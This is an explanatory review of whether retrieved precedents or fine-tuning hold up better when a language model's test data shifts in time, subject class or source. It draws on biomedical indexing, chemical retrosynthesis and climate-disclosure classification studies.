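# Retrieved Precedents or Fine-Tuning: Which Generalises Better When a Language Model's Test Data Shifts in Time and Subject Class?

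## The methods compared and the ways test data can shift

A large language model is trained on a broad body of text and usually needs adapting before it does a specialised job well. People who have a store of past cases with known answers can use it to adapt a model in two ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on those cases, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and, for each new case, adds a few similar past cases with their answers, called precedents, to the prompt. Either method can raise accuracy on new cases that resemble the stored ones. It is less clear which method's gain lasts when the new cases come from later years or from subjects missing from the store.

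The US National Library of Medicine faces a version of this problem every year. It labels biomedical papers with terms from a controlled vocabulary, the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), so that people can search its PubMed database by topic. A neural network now does much of the labelling. According to the Library's *MTIX* (2024), the Library trained the network on millions of papers published between 2007 and 2022, and it reached an F1 score of 74%, against 58% for the rule-based system before it. (F1 combines precision, the share of assigned headings that are right, with recall, the share of right headings that the system assigned.) The test papers dated from 2017 to 2022, inside the training period. But the vocabulary changes every year, and in January 2026 the Library warned in *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026) that the network would keep assigning some 2025 headings for two to three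 months, until it was retrained.

For example, in 2025 the Library introduced the heading "Generative Artificial Intelligence", which covers papers on ChatGPT. The Library had indexed papers on the subject from 2023 and 2024 under the broader "Artificial Intelligence", according to the Czech medical library's record of the heading, NLK's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The Library does not usually relabel old papers when it adds a heading, according to its *Annual MeSH Processing for 2025* (2024).

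Suppose a language model has to label a 2025 paper on chatbots in clinics, and every labelled paper available is from 2024 or earlier, when such papers had a different heading. Fine-tuning on those papers teaches the model the old heading, and retrieval fetches several very similar papers with the old heading attached, so both methods push the model towards the wrong answer. If someone now adds forty correctly labelled 2025 papers to the store, retrieval can use them immediately, while the fine-tuned model needs another round of training. Fine-tuning could have the advantage where the headings are stable and only the wording of papers has changed, because thousands of training examples may have taught the model a general rule that a handful of imperfect matches would not convey.

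### What each method does with the same labelled pool

The pool consists of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where x is a paper's title and abstract and y is its correct headings. The usual baseline is zero-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains only an instruction and the new x.

Full fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights. For each pair, the training program computes the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and then adjusts all the weights slightly to raise it. In the notation of *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), training maximises the sum of log p(y_t | x, y_<t) over all the tokens of all the answers, where y_<t stands for the answer tokens before the current one. At test time the model receives only the new x, so the past cases in the pool can affect its answer only through the weights.

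Hu and colleagues proposed LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. It freezes every original weight and adds the product of two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), to a weight matrix W₀ (d by k), so that a layer with input h computes W₀h + BAh. Training changes only A and B, and B starts at zero so that the adapted model is initially identical to the original. Keeping r small keeps the number of trained weights low. A square matrix of side 12,288, the width of OpenAI's GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, whereas with r = 2 the two added matrices together hold about 49,000. On standard language benchmarks, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning. Those benchmarks mostly drew their training and test items from the same sources, so the results don't show whether the two methods perform equally well on shifted data.

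An in-context example is a solved case placed in the prompt before the new input. Given the examples C = x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k and the new input x, the model computes p(y | C, x), the probability of an answer y. Its weights do not change. The choice of examples can affect accuracy a good deal. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, drew five random sets of examples for one sentiment task and got accuracies from 86.9% to 95.8%.

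Their remedy was similarity retrieval. A smaller model, the sentence encoder, turns every input in the pool into a vector. It does the same to each new input, and a search finds the k pool items with the nearest vectors. Those items go into the prompt with their answers. On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 answered 46% exactly right with the ten nearest examples and 31% with the ten farthest.

A control experiment in the same paper helps show how much the precedents contribute. GPT-3 had to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, given three examples from a different dataset, SST-2. It scored 88.0% with random examples and 92.0% with retrieved ones. A majority vote over the retrieved answers, without GPT-3, scored 50.2%, about what guessing would give. So nearly all of the accuracy came from what GPT-3 could already do with a few examples. But after the team fine-tuned the encoder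 on SST-2, the vote alone reached 92.5%, and GPT-3 added only one point.

It seems that a precedent can help by supplying an answer to copy or by showing what the task is. Shifted data harms the first use more, because an outdated label is useless as an answer to copy but may still convey the format and the general idea.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the wider term for answering with retrieved material in the prompt, whether that material is solved cases or documents that state the answer. Results for one kind do not necessarily apply to the other. For example, a model might be asked which publication type replaced "Congress" in PubMed in 2026. The Library's January 2026 bulletin gives the answer, "Conference Proceedings", so a model with the bulletin in its prompt only has to extract it. Records of earlier renamings are similar solved cases, but they would not contain the answer.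 When a model labels a brand-new paper, no document lists the paper's headings yet, so the model has to work by analogy from papers already labelled. A precedent can be correct about its own case and still mislead about another, whereas a document usually fails because it is out of date or irrelevant.

Retrieval-conditioned fine-tuning combines the two approaches by including retrieved examples in the training inputs. For each pair (x, y) in the pool, a search finds the nearest neighbours among the *other* pairs, because retrieving the pair itself would put the answer in the prompt. The model is then trained to produce the correct y given x, the neighbours and their answers. In *Reaction precedents extend retrosynthetic prediction beyond training coverage*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a chemistry model this way with five precedents per input, alongside a second model that received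 only the input.

Such training can teach a model a way of using precedents as well as the task, and it can also teach bad habits. *Contrast Matters* (2026) describes a translation model that was trained only with similar examples. When nothing in the prompt resembled the sentence to translate, the model copied one example's answer word for word.

### Kinds of shift

A clean split is a test set from the same period, source and classes as the training data. Researchers usually make one by shuffling the data and setting part of it aside. A time-shifted split holds only items later than all the training data, and a class-shifted split holds only items from subject classes or types that the researchers withheld from training. In a source shift, the kind of document changes, for example from newspaper articles to company filings, while the task and labels stay the same.

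These names describe how someone built the test, but the effect on each method depends on what changed statistically, which the names don't specify. The usual vocabulary for statistical changes comes from work such as *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), which tried to standardise the field's inconsistent terms. Let p(x) be the distribution of inputs, p(y) the distribution of labels, and p(y|x) the probability of a label given an input. Dataset shift is any difference between training and test data in the joint distribution of x and y.

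In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. Papers from 2025 use words and study designs that papers from 2015 did not, but a paper on broken hips still belongs under "Hip Fractures". Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured the effect of drift in text by training a separate small language model on each year of web pages. The models predicted text worse the further the test year was from the training year, and the decline was steeper for later years than for earlier ones. Withholding a subject can cause covariate shift too. If the task is to recognise clinical trials and the training set has no cardiology papers, the cardiology vocabulary is new at test time but the definition of a trial is the same. Retrieval then has to rely on more distant neighbours, and a fine-tuned model has to extrapolate.

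Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, means that p(y) changes while p(x|y), the make-up of the items under each label, stays the same. This alone can change the right answer for an item, because the new p(y|x) is proportional to the old p(y|x) multiplied by p_test(y)/p_train(y). Suppose a heading applies to 10% of papers in the training years and 30% later on. A paper that had a 20% chance of deserving the heading now has a 49% chance, even though its text is the same. Fine-tuning tends to build the old frequencies into the weights, while retrieved precedents may reflect the new ones if the store contains recent cases. Frequencies can also change within only one group, for instance for AI papers in radiology but not in dentistry, which *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) calls conditional probability shift.

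Withholding a whole label from training is the extreme case. The label's training frequency is then zero, so the ratio in the formula has a zero denominator and reweighting cannot correct for the label's absence. A conventional classifier with a fixed list of outputs cannot produce the label, but a language model can if the prompt names it or a precedent shows it.

Concept shift, more often called concept drift, is a change in p(y|x). In the strict definition, p(x) stays fixed. The chatbot paper is an example, since the correct heading for the same abstract changed between 2024 and 2025. Some of these changes are easy to repair. When "Congress" became "Conference Proceedings", the Library could replace the old term across its records. It can't do that for "Artificial Intelligence", because many papers under that heading have nothing to do with generative models, and someone would have to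 reread the papers to tell which ones do.

Similarity retrieval is particularly vulnerable to concept drift. *TabDivER* (2026), a paper on models for tables of data, uses the term "retrieval drift" for past cases that closely match the new one but carry outdated labels. Better search does not fix this and may make it worse. Concept shift can also occur between fields at the same point in time. For example, if the task is to pick out large trials, 200 patients may count as large for a rare disease but small for heart attacks, so a model trained on one field can apply the wrong threshold in the other.

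Real time-shifted splits tend to mix all of these. Cases in which p(x) and p(y|x) change together seem fairly ordinary in dated text, although Moreno-Torres and colleagues set them aside as rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Liu, Han and Huang (2026) argue in *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* that several shifts usually occur at once in clinical, legal and scientific documents. They fine-tuned a classifier to assign subject categories to computer-science abstracts from 1991–2010. It scored 62.4 in micro-F1 (F1 pooled over all the label decisions) on other abstracts from those years, and 45.9 on abstracts from 2021–2025. A classifier trained on the later years scored 72.2 on the same later abstracts. The later abstracts were therefore not especially hard to label, and the drop from 62.4 to 45.9 probably understates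 the effect of the mismatch between training and test years, although the second classifier may also have had more papers to learn from.

### What "unseen" can mean

Fine-tuning involves two bodies of data, the training set and the test set. Retrieval adds a third, the retrieval corpus, which the system searches. The corpus need not match the training set, and forgetting this causes much confusion.

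A subject heading can be unseen in fine-tuning but still appear in the retrieval corpus. The prompt may then include several correctly labelled papers under that heading, so a good score shows that the model can use fresh evidence. If the heading is missing from the corpus too, the search still returns k neighbours, but they all belong to other classes. A good score in that case would be a much stronger sign of generalisation.

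The reverse mismatch can also occur. A hospital might fine-tune a model on records that it later has to delete from its searchable store. The remaining precedents would then steer the model away from a class it was trained on.

Sun and colleagues separated these possibilities by withholding years or reaction types from both training and corpus, then enlarging only the corpus while keeping the weights and test items fixed. One result from outside language hints that the contents of the corpus matter in their own right. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) reports that a time-series model did best in unfamiliar domains when its examples came from those domains rather than from the ones it had trained on.

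A fair comparison gives both methods the same pool of evidence with the same cut-off date. Suppose a fine-tuned model has learned from papers up to 2022, a retrieval system draws on papers up to 2025, and retrieval does better on papers from 2026. The three extra years of evidence might explain the whole result. The improvement would still be useful, since adding a record to a store is much easier than retraining a model, but it would not show that retrieval generalises better from the same evidence.

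### Measuring how much of a gain survives

A convenient summary is the retained gain:

retained gain = (method's score − baseline's score, on the shifted split) ÷ (method's score − baseline's score, on the clean split)

The baseline is the same model without the adaptation, normally zero-shot. If the method helps on the clean split, a value of 1 means the whole gain remains after the shift, 0 means none of it does, and a negative value means the method now does worse than the baseline. The example below uses invented accuracies, in per cent.

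| | Clean split | Shifted split | Gain, clean | Gain, shifted | Retained gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 40 | 40 | | | |
| Fine-tuning | 80 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Retrieval | 70 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |

Fine-tuning leads by ten points on the clean split but trails by ten on the shifted data, so anyone choosing by the clean split would pick the method that does worse under shift.

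The ratio is unreliable when the clean gain is tiny. A method that scores 41 on the clean split and 42 on the shifted one has a retained gain of 2.0 but is close to useless. The 2.0 is also mostly noise, because an accuracy near 40% measured on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The true clean gain could easily be zero, which would make the ratio undefined.

A subtler problem is that retained gain can rise because the baseline falls. Suppose zero-shot accuracy on the shifted split in the table were 30 instead of 40. Fine-tuning's retained gain would double to 0.5 and retrieval's would rise to 1.0, though neither method would have got any more items right. Baselines do fall in practice. One general-purpose model that Sun and colleagues tested without precedents solved 27.49% of the reactions in their 2001–2024 test set and 22.85% of those from 2025.

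The baseline can move in either direction. Thomas and colleagues found that two recent OpenAI models did worse on later years of a citation-prediction benchmark and better on later years of a set of news questions. When the baseline is close to the maximum score, even an excellent method can improve on it only slightly, which is enough to lower the method's ratio.

Thomas and colleagues controlled for differences in difficulty between test years by comparing each model with one trained on data from the test year. This requires training data from the shifted period, which may be available in a retrospective study but is not available to someone deploying a model today. Without such a reference model, a retained gain is informative only alongside the four scores used to calculate it.

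## Chemical reactions: withholding years and reaction types

Patents describe millions of chemical reactions. Each patent has a date, and software can sort the reactions by type, so researchers can withhold years or types from a model and measure the effect. Sun and colleagues, mostly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, did both.

The task was retrosynthesis, which means naming the starting materials a chemist could use to make a target molecule. If the target contains an amide bond, for instance, a reasonable answer is the acid and the amine that join to form it.

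### Reaction templates, and how models without retrieval cope with new ones

A reaction template describes the atoms and bonds that change in a reaction and ignores the rest of the molecule, so two reactions can share a template even if their molecules look quite different. But templates are narrow. Tanovic, Wieczorek and Duarte (2025), in *An exploration of dataset bias in single-step retrosynthesis prediction*, extracted about 10,000 of them from 1.1 million US patent reactions. The most common template forms a bond between carbon and nitrogen, and the next two differ from it only in the leaving group, the fragment that detaches as the bond forms. The ten most common templates covered 30% of the training reactions, and half of all templates occurred fewer than 12 times.

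Tanovic and colleagues then tested three specialised models, none of which used retrieval, on reactions from a second database. When the molecules were new but the templates were familiar, the models' top-10 accuracy (the share of targets for which the recorded answer is among the model's first ten) was 5 to 12 percentage points lower than on their original test set. When the templates were also new, the best model's top-10 accuracy was 2%.

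Time matters partly because new reaction types appear and spread. Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, studied the reverse task of predicting a reaction's product, and found that accuracy fell steadily as the test year moved further past the training data. One example is the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, first reported in 1994. A model trained on patents up to 1996, which contained only one Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, predicted 5.2% of such reactions correctly. Models trained on later patents, which contained far more examples, predicted over 60% correctly.

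A model handles a withheld reaction type better if close relatives of that type stay in the training data. When Bradshaw and colleagues withheld only the Suzuki couplings in which a chlorine atom leaves, accuracy on them fell by less than ten points. Accuracy fell much more when they withheld every Suzuki coupling. This matters for interpreting the results of Sun and colleagues, who withheld templates at random and so left many close relatives in the training data.

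### Two models trained on the same reactions

Sun and colleagues collected 2,712,259 reactions for training, mainly from US and European patents published between 1976 and 2024. They set aside 3,798 other reactions from 2001–2024 as a historical test set and 1,886 reactions from 2025 as a time-shifted one. No target molecule appears in more than one of these sets.

They then fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open language model with about four billion weights, updating all the weights in each. In both training and testing, the direct model received only the target molecule, while the retrieval model also received five precedents. Both learned to write the target's fragments and the leaving groups before the starting materials.

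To find precedents, a program turns each molecule into a fingerprint, a string of bits that records which small arrangements of atoms occur in it. It then ranks past reactions by how similar their product is to the target. Similarity is the number of bits set in both fingerprints divided by the number set in either. The five closest reactions go into the prompt with their starting materials. The search can't use the reaction type, because nobody knows it until the question has been answered.

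Some earlier work on retrieval in chemistry gave the model much more direct help. Qian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Chemistry Augmented with Text Retrieval*, trained a system on older patents, tested it on newer ones, and let it search paragraphs of patent text. When the searchable text included the newer patents, the top result for 58% of the retrosynthesis questions was the paragraph describing the reaction being tested, so the system could often look up the answer. Sun and colleagues made sure that no test molecule appeared as a product in the retrieval corpus, so their retrieval model had to work by analogy.

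The main measure is Top-1 accuracy, the share of targets for which the model's first answer exactly matches the recorded starting materials. Without training or precedents, Qwen3-4B scored zero on both test sets.

### Withholding half of the reaction types

In the first experiment, Sun and colleagues withheld about half of the templates found in the test sets. They removed every reaction with a withheld template from both the training data and the retrieval corpus, which took out 33% to 42% of all records. They did this for three random selections of templates, and trained a direct model and a retrieval model on each reduced dataset.

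They then froze the retrieval model's weights and replaced its reduced corpus with the full one. The test questions, search procedure and prompt format stayed the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the added records. The table gives Top-1 accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three selections.

| Test reactions | Direct model | Retrieval model, reduced corpus | Same weights, full corpus |
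| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld types, 2001–2024 | 4.1 | 13.0 | 58.0 |
| Withheld types, 2025 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 23.1 |
| Retained types, 2001–2024 | 66.1 | 69.9 | 68.5 |
| Retained types, 2025 | 40.7 | 38.2 | 34.6 |

The main result is the rise from 13.0% to 58.0% on withheld reaction types. The model could use precedents that showed these types even though it had not trained on them, so this kind of training seems to teach a model how to use a precedent as well as particular reactions. Sun and colleagues interpret the result the same way.

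On the 2025 reactions, the same change raised accuracy from 4.9% to 23.1%. These reactions involve both kinds of shift, since their types were missing from training and their molecules come from later patents. The relative improvement is about the same as on the historical set, but the model still got more than three quarters of the 2025 reactions wrong.

The first two columns give a fairer comparison of the two methods because both models have the same evidence there. On withheld types, the retrieval model led by about nine points on the historical set but by only 1.5 points on the 2025 set. On retained types from 2025, the direct model was ahead, although most of its lead came from one of the three selections.

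Each model's overall score is the average of its scores on the withheld and retained reactions, weighted by the number of reactions in each group. On the historical set, the retrieval model scored 41.1% and the direct model 34.7%. This lead of more than six points disappeared on the 2025 set, where the retrieval model scored 21.3% and the direct model 21.7%.

The bottom two rows also show that enlarging the corpus lowered accuracy on retained types, by 1.4 points on the historical set and 3.6 points on the 2025 set. Accuracy fell in all three selections, probably because the prompt has room for only five precedents, so reactions of the newly added types can displace precedents of the type the target needs.

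Enlarging the corpus helped rare types much less on the later reactions. For withheld templates with 100 or fewer records in the full corpus, it added 36.7 points on the historical set but 7.6 on the 2025 set. For templates with more than 10,000 records, accuracy on the 2025 set rose from about 4% to 32%. A search over 2.7 million reactions will usually find a common type among molecules like the target, but it will find a rare type only if one of the few examples has a similar product, which seems to occur much less often for new patents.

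### Withholding recent years

The second experiment withheld years instead of reaction types. Sun and colleagues trained a retrieval model on the 1.72 million reactions recorded before 2017, with a corpus from the same years. They then froze the model and added the 991,297 reactions from 2017–2024 to the corpus. Accuracy rose from 58.6% to 70.7% on the historical set and from 28.7% to 36.5% on the 2025 set.

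As a check, they tried the same change on USPTO-50K, a standard benchmark of reactions from patents published between 1976 and 2016. Accuracy barely changed, from 73.5% to 73.3%. That makes sense, since the added records all come from after 2016.

Someone with a million new records must decide whether to add them to the corpus or retrain on them. The next table compares the frozen models with models trained on everything, again by Top-1 accuracy in per cent. The rows on missing types combine withheld and retained reactions, weighted by the number of each and averaged over the three selections.

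| Model | 2001–2024 set | 2025 set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval model, recent years missing | 58.6 | 28.7 |
| Same weights, recent years added to corpus | 70.7 | 36.5 |
| Retrieval model, half of types missing | 41.1 | 21.3 |
| Same weights, missing types added to corpus | 63.3 | 28.8 |
| Direct model trained on everything | 62.0 | 36.4 |
| Retrieval model trained on everything, full corpus | 72.4 | 39.4 |

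For missing years, enlarging the corpus did at least as well as training a direct model on all the data. Sun and colleagues emphasise this result, which is a strong one for anyone who wants to avoid retraining.

The result for missing types is less favourable. With the full corpus, the frozen model slightly beat the fully trained direct model on historical reactions (63.3% against 62.0%) but was 7.6 points behind it on 2025 reactions. Both experiments left out roughly the same number of records, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that the model trained on pre-2017 data had already learned most of the types and needed only recent examples, whereas the model in the other experiment relied on the search to supply the right type every time.

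The gap between retrieval and direct models also looks different when we compare how much each gained from the same records. Training a direct model on all years rather than only those before 2017 raised its accuracy by 11.2 points on the historical set and 10.6 points on the 2025 set. Adding the same records to the retrieval model's corpus raised its accuracy by 12.1 and 7.8 points. The records therefore helped about as much in training as in retrieval for historical reactions, and somewhat more in training for later ones. However, the 2017–2024 records made the corpus larger and more varied as well as more recent, and the experiment can't separate the effects of size, variety and recency.

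A large corpus also can't fully make up for very narrow training. Sun and colleagues trained another retrieval model only on the USPTO-50K training set. Giving it the full corpus of 2.71 million reactions raised its accuracy on the 2025 set from 14.5% to 21.2%, but the model trained on the whole dataset scored 39.4% with the same corpus.

### How the leads change between the two test sets

When both models had access to all the data, the retrieval model beat the direct model by 10.4 points on the historical set (72.4% against 62.0%) but by only 3.0 points on the 2025 set (39.4% against 36.4%). For the models trained on pre-2017 data, the lead shrank from 7.8 points to 2.9.

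The three-point lead is not very secure. With 1,886 test reactions, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and Sun and colleagues did not repeat the training to measure how much scores vary between runs. The lead also depended on details of training. In the main version, each training example came with five precedents drawn at random from the ten closest. When the team always used the closest five instead, the retrieval model scored 36.8% on the 2025 set, almost the same as the direct model. When they left out the step of writing fragments and leaving groups, retrieval raised accuracy from 58.3% to 70.1% on the historical set but lowered it from 35.6% to 34.4% on the 2025 set. Testing that version only on historical reactions would therefore have wrongly suggested that retrieval gives a large benefit on new patents.

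The ranking also changes for general-purpose models, which had no fine-tuning for this task. Sun and colleagues tested 14 of them with and without precedents. The best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, rose from 27.49% to 69.33% on the historical set with five precedents, above the direct model's 62.0%. On the 2025 set it rose from 22.85% to 35.74%, slightly below the direct model's 36.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also beat the direct model by two points on historical reactions, but fell six points behind it on those from 2025.

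The direct model kept 0.59 of its gain on the 2025 set, the retrieval model kept 0.54, and Gemini with precedents kept 0.31. Gemini's number is not strictly comparable, because its baseline without precedents was above 20% while the small model's was zero. Still, these results don't suggest that retrieval is more durable than fine-tuning. Retrieval did better than fine-tuning alone mainly where the test reactions came from the same period as the corpus.

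The lead may shrink partly because of how the historical set was built. Patents often describe many variations on one reaction, and Sun and colleagues split their sets by target molecule rather than by patent. When choosing precedents for training, they excluded records from the same patent that might disclose the answer, but the only safeguard they describe for the test sets is removing identical products. A historical test reaction may therefore well have close variants from its own patent in the corpus, while a 2025 reaction rarely will.

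Bradshaw and colleagues measured how much such relatives can matter for a model without retrieval. Their product-prediction model scored 65% on a random split, 58% when they put all of each document's reactions in either training or test data, and 55% when they did the same for each author. A model that receives the nearest past reactions in its prompt could benefit even more from relatives, but neither study tests this directly.

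The 2025 reactions also seem to be harder in general. Sun and colleagues tested eight specialised models released by other groups, without retraining them, and these lost 19% to 36% of their accuracy from one test set to the other. The direct model lost 41%, the retrieval model 46%, and Gemini with precedents 48%. Greater difficulty therefore probably explains much of the fall, but the models that used the new dataset lost more than the eight released models, and those that used precedents lost the most.

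The retrieval model's lead in top-10 accuracy, however, didn't shrink. It was 8.4 points on the historical set (92.7% against 84.3%) and 10.2 points on the 2025 set (74.9% against 64.7%). The increase may not mean much, because the high scores on the historical set left less room for a lead. But precedents clearly still helped the model include the right answer in its top ten, and its weakness on later reactions was mostly in ranking that answer first.

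It isn't obvious which measure matters more. A chemist can often make a molecule in several ways, and *When Single Answer Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that checking against one recorded answer can therefore mislead. If a target has both an amide bond and a bond between two aromatic rings, the patented route may form either bond last, and a model that predicts the other gets no credit even if its route would work. A precedent can improve a Top-1 score by indicating which of two good routes the patent used.

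Sun and colleagues also tested the models inside programs that plan whole syntheses and need a list of candidate reactions at every step. This more practical test used 150 new target molecules from 2025 patents, and the two models nearly tied. At the largest search budget, the retrieval model solved more targets in one of the three planning programs and the direct model solved more in the other two, with gaps of about two points or less.

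### When the precedents show the wrong reaction

Similar products can come from different reactions. In the example of the target with two important bonds, a search might return five molecules with nearly the same structure whose patents all describe forming the amide bond last, while the target's patent describes forming the other bond last.

To measure how much this matters, Sun and colleagues changed the rule for choosing precedents while keeping the full corpus. One test excluded every reaction that shared the correct answer's template and filled the prompt with the next most similar reactions. Another allowed only reactions with the correct template. Both rules depend on the correct answer, so neither can be used in practice. The results for the 2025 set, in per cent, cover two general-purpose models and the retrieval model trained on everything.

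| Model | No precedents | Normal search | Matching template excluded | Matching template only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.85 | 35.74 | 19.35 | 73.49 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.85 | 30.70 | 8.43 | 77.15 |
| Retrieval model | | 39.40 | 30.01 | 50.11 |

Both general-purpose models did worse with precedents of the wrong type than with none, and DeepSeek's accuracy fell by almost half. On the historical set, however, such precedents raised Gemini's score from 27.49% to 37.15% and slightly lowered DeepSeek's.

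The retrieval model's 30.01% was also below the direct model's 36.4%, even though both had trained on all of these types. The difference was larger on the historical set, 47.1% against 62.0%. The retrieval model appears to have relied on its precedents enough that bad ones outweighed what it had learned in training.

The last column shows how much accuracy depends on the search. With precedents of the right type, DeepSeek answered 77% of the 2025 questions correctly. These scores overstate what a better search could achieve, because five precedents with the same template largely reveal which bond to break. But they do show that the general-purpose models could usually apply a suitable precedent to an unfamiliar molecule, and that finding one was harder. How similar a precedent has to be is also a question in other sciences, and the section on materials returns to it.

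A larger corpus is not necessarily better, either. Sun and colleagues repeated the test of general-purpose models with a different collection of 6.6 million reactions, more than twice the size of their own. On the 2025 set, five of the seven models accessed through company interfaces did worse with precedents from that collection than with none. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 19.19% to 11.93%. On the historical set, only one of the seven did worse, by about half a point. Poor precedents thus reduced performance mainly on the later reactions, where a user would have no recorded answers with which to detect the drop.

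### Missing from training, or missing everywhere

The full corpus contained the withheld types, so the rise from 13.0% to 58.0% shows recovery from a gap in the training data. Only the retrieval model's scores with the reduced corpus, 13.0% on historical reactions and 4.9% on reactions from 2025, show how it performs when a type is missing from both the training data and the corpus.

Precedents of other types still helped somewhat in that situation. The retrieval model's first ten suggestions included the recorded answer for 29% of the withheld-type reactions from 2025, compared with 18% for the direct model. A chemist willing to read ten suggestions would notice the difference. Both figures are far above the 2% that Tanovic and colleagues found for new templates, possibly because random withholding left so many closely related reactions in the data.

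The 2025 test set doesn't contain any new reaction types. Sun and colleagues removed templates with fewer than six records before dividing the data by year, and every template in the 2025 set has at least one example from before 2025. The set therefore tests new molecules and a new mix of known reactions. A reaction type first reported in 2025 would be missing from both the weights and the corpus until someone added a record of it. Even then, the results for rare templates suggest that the first few records would help only with targets similar enough for the search to find those records.

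## Climate disclosures: when similar examples stop helping

Similar precedents still helped with chemical reactions from 2025, though much less than with earlier reactions. In a study of companies' statements about climate change, similar examples stopped helping almost entirely once the type of document changed.

In *What Transfers Under Source Shift?*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked language models to sort climate statements into four categories from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which published recommendations on what companies should tell investors. Governance covers who oversees climate matters, Strategy covers how climate change affects the business, Risk Management covers how the company finds and handles climate risks, and Metrics & Targets covers the numbers it tracks. Researchers have mostly tested classifiers for this task on annual and sustainability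 reports, but analysts also find climate statements in press releases and earnings calls.

### Two collections with the same four labels

The first collection consists of paragraphs from company reports. Li and colleagues used 1,000 of them to adapt the models and another 320 as the clean test set. The shifted test set has 593 short passages from documents that the TCFD listed as good examples of disclosure. It is called the showcase set below, to avoid confusion with in-context examples.

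The report and showcase texts differ a good deal. The median report paragraph has 436 characters, compared with 151 for the median showcase passage. A simple classifier correctly identified a passage's collection 81% of the time. The mix of categories differs too. Strategy makes up 62% of the report collection, while the largest category in the showcase set is Risk Management, at 31%.

The labels were also made differently. According to ClimateBERT's *Dataset Card for tcfd_recommendations*, the dataset's creators and a group of finance students labelled the report paragraphs. The showcase labels are cruder. The TCFD had filed each document under one of 11 recommended disclosures, each of which belongs to one of the four categories. A software tool then extracted five key sentences from each document, and every sentence took its document's label, according to the *Dataset Card for "TCFD_disclosure"*.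 A sentence about emissions figures could therefore be labelled Strategy because its document was. So the source shift in this study probably combines covariate shift, label shift and concept shift.

### Eleven models and four kinds of adaptation

The eleven models were five from Alibaba's Qwen family, three of Meta's Llama models, Mistral's Ministral-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. The newest came out in February 2026. Li and colleagues adapted them in four ways:

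- Definitions: the prompt explains the categories, at one of four levels of detail, and contains no solved cases.
- Random examples: every prompt contains the same eight labelled report paragraphs, two from each category.
- Similarity retrieval: each prompt contains the three, five or eight report paragraphs most similar to the new passage, with a cap of two or three per category. One version, TF-IDF, measures similarity by shared words and gives rare words more weight. The other, dense retrieval, compares vectors from a sentence encoder.
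- LoRA: four of the open models trained on 800 report paragraphs, with 200 more for choosing the best version. The training prompts named the categories but did not define them.

The table gives average gains in points of macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the four categories with equal weight. The baseline for LoRA and both kinds of examples is the same model with short definitions and no examples. The baseline for definitions is the model with only the category names.

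| Method | Models | Gain on reports | Gain on showcase set | Retained gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, with short definitions at test time | 4 | 14.1 | 3.7 | 0.26 |
| TF-IDF retrieval | 11 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Dense retrieval | 11 | 7.9 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Random examples | 11 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.79 |
| Longer definitions | 11 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 1.8 |

The methods that helped most on reports lost most of their gain on the showcase set. TF-IDF retrieval lowered the showcase scores of four of the eleven models, including Llama-4-Scout, which fell from 67.0 to 63.0. Random examples beat TF-IDF retrieval on this set for nine of the eleven models, and beat dense retrieval for nine as well.

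The evidence that retrieval loses its advantage on the showcase set is stronger than the evidence that random examples do better there. Li and colleagues chose the number of retrieved examples for each model by its score on reports, which favours retrieval on reports. When every method used eight examples, two per category, TF-IDF retrieval led random examples by 2.5 points on reports and trailed by a small margin, 1.2 points, on the showcase set. The random method also used a single set of eight paragraphs. Liu and colleagues' random sets for GPT-3, described earlier, differed by up to nine points on one task, so another eight paragraphs might have done noticeably better or worse.

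### LoRA and retrieval on the same four models

The table above is a poor guide to which method is best, because the LoRA averages cover four models and the others cover eleven. For a fairer comparison, the next table uses the per-model scores to average macro-F1 over only the four models fine-tuned with LoRA.

| Method | Reports | Showcase set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short definitions only | 57.7 | 63.6 |
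| Longer definitions only | 56.3 | 66.3 |
| Random examples | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| TF-IDF retrieval | 66.8 | 64.6 |
| Dense retrieval | 67.1 | 65.8 |
| LoRA, category names only | 71.3 | 65.9 |
| LoRA, with short definitions | 71.8 | 67.3 |

LoRA with short definitions had the highest average on both test sets, but its lead shrank from 4.7 points to 1.5 over dense retrieval and from about 11 points to 1.4 over random examples. Li and colleagues conclude that "simpler is often safer" when the source changes. This fits how much of each gain remained, but LoRA, the most elaborate method, still scored slightly higher on these four models. A score of about 66 on 593 passages has a standard error of roughly two points, so the showcase results are close to a tie.

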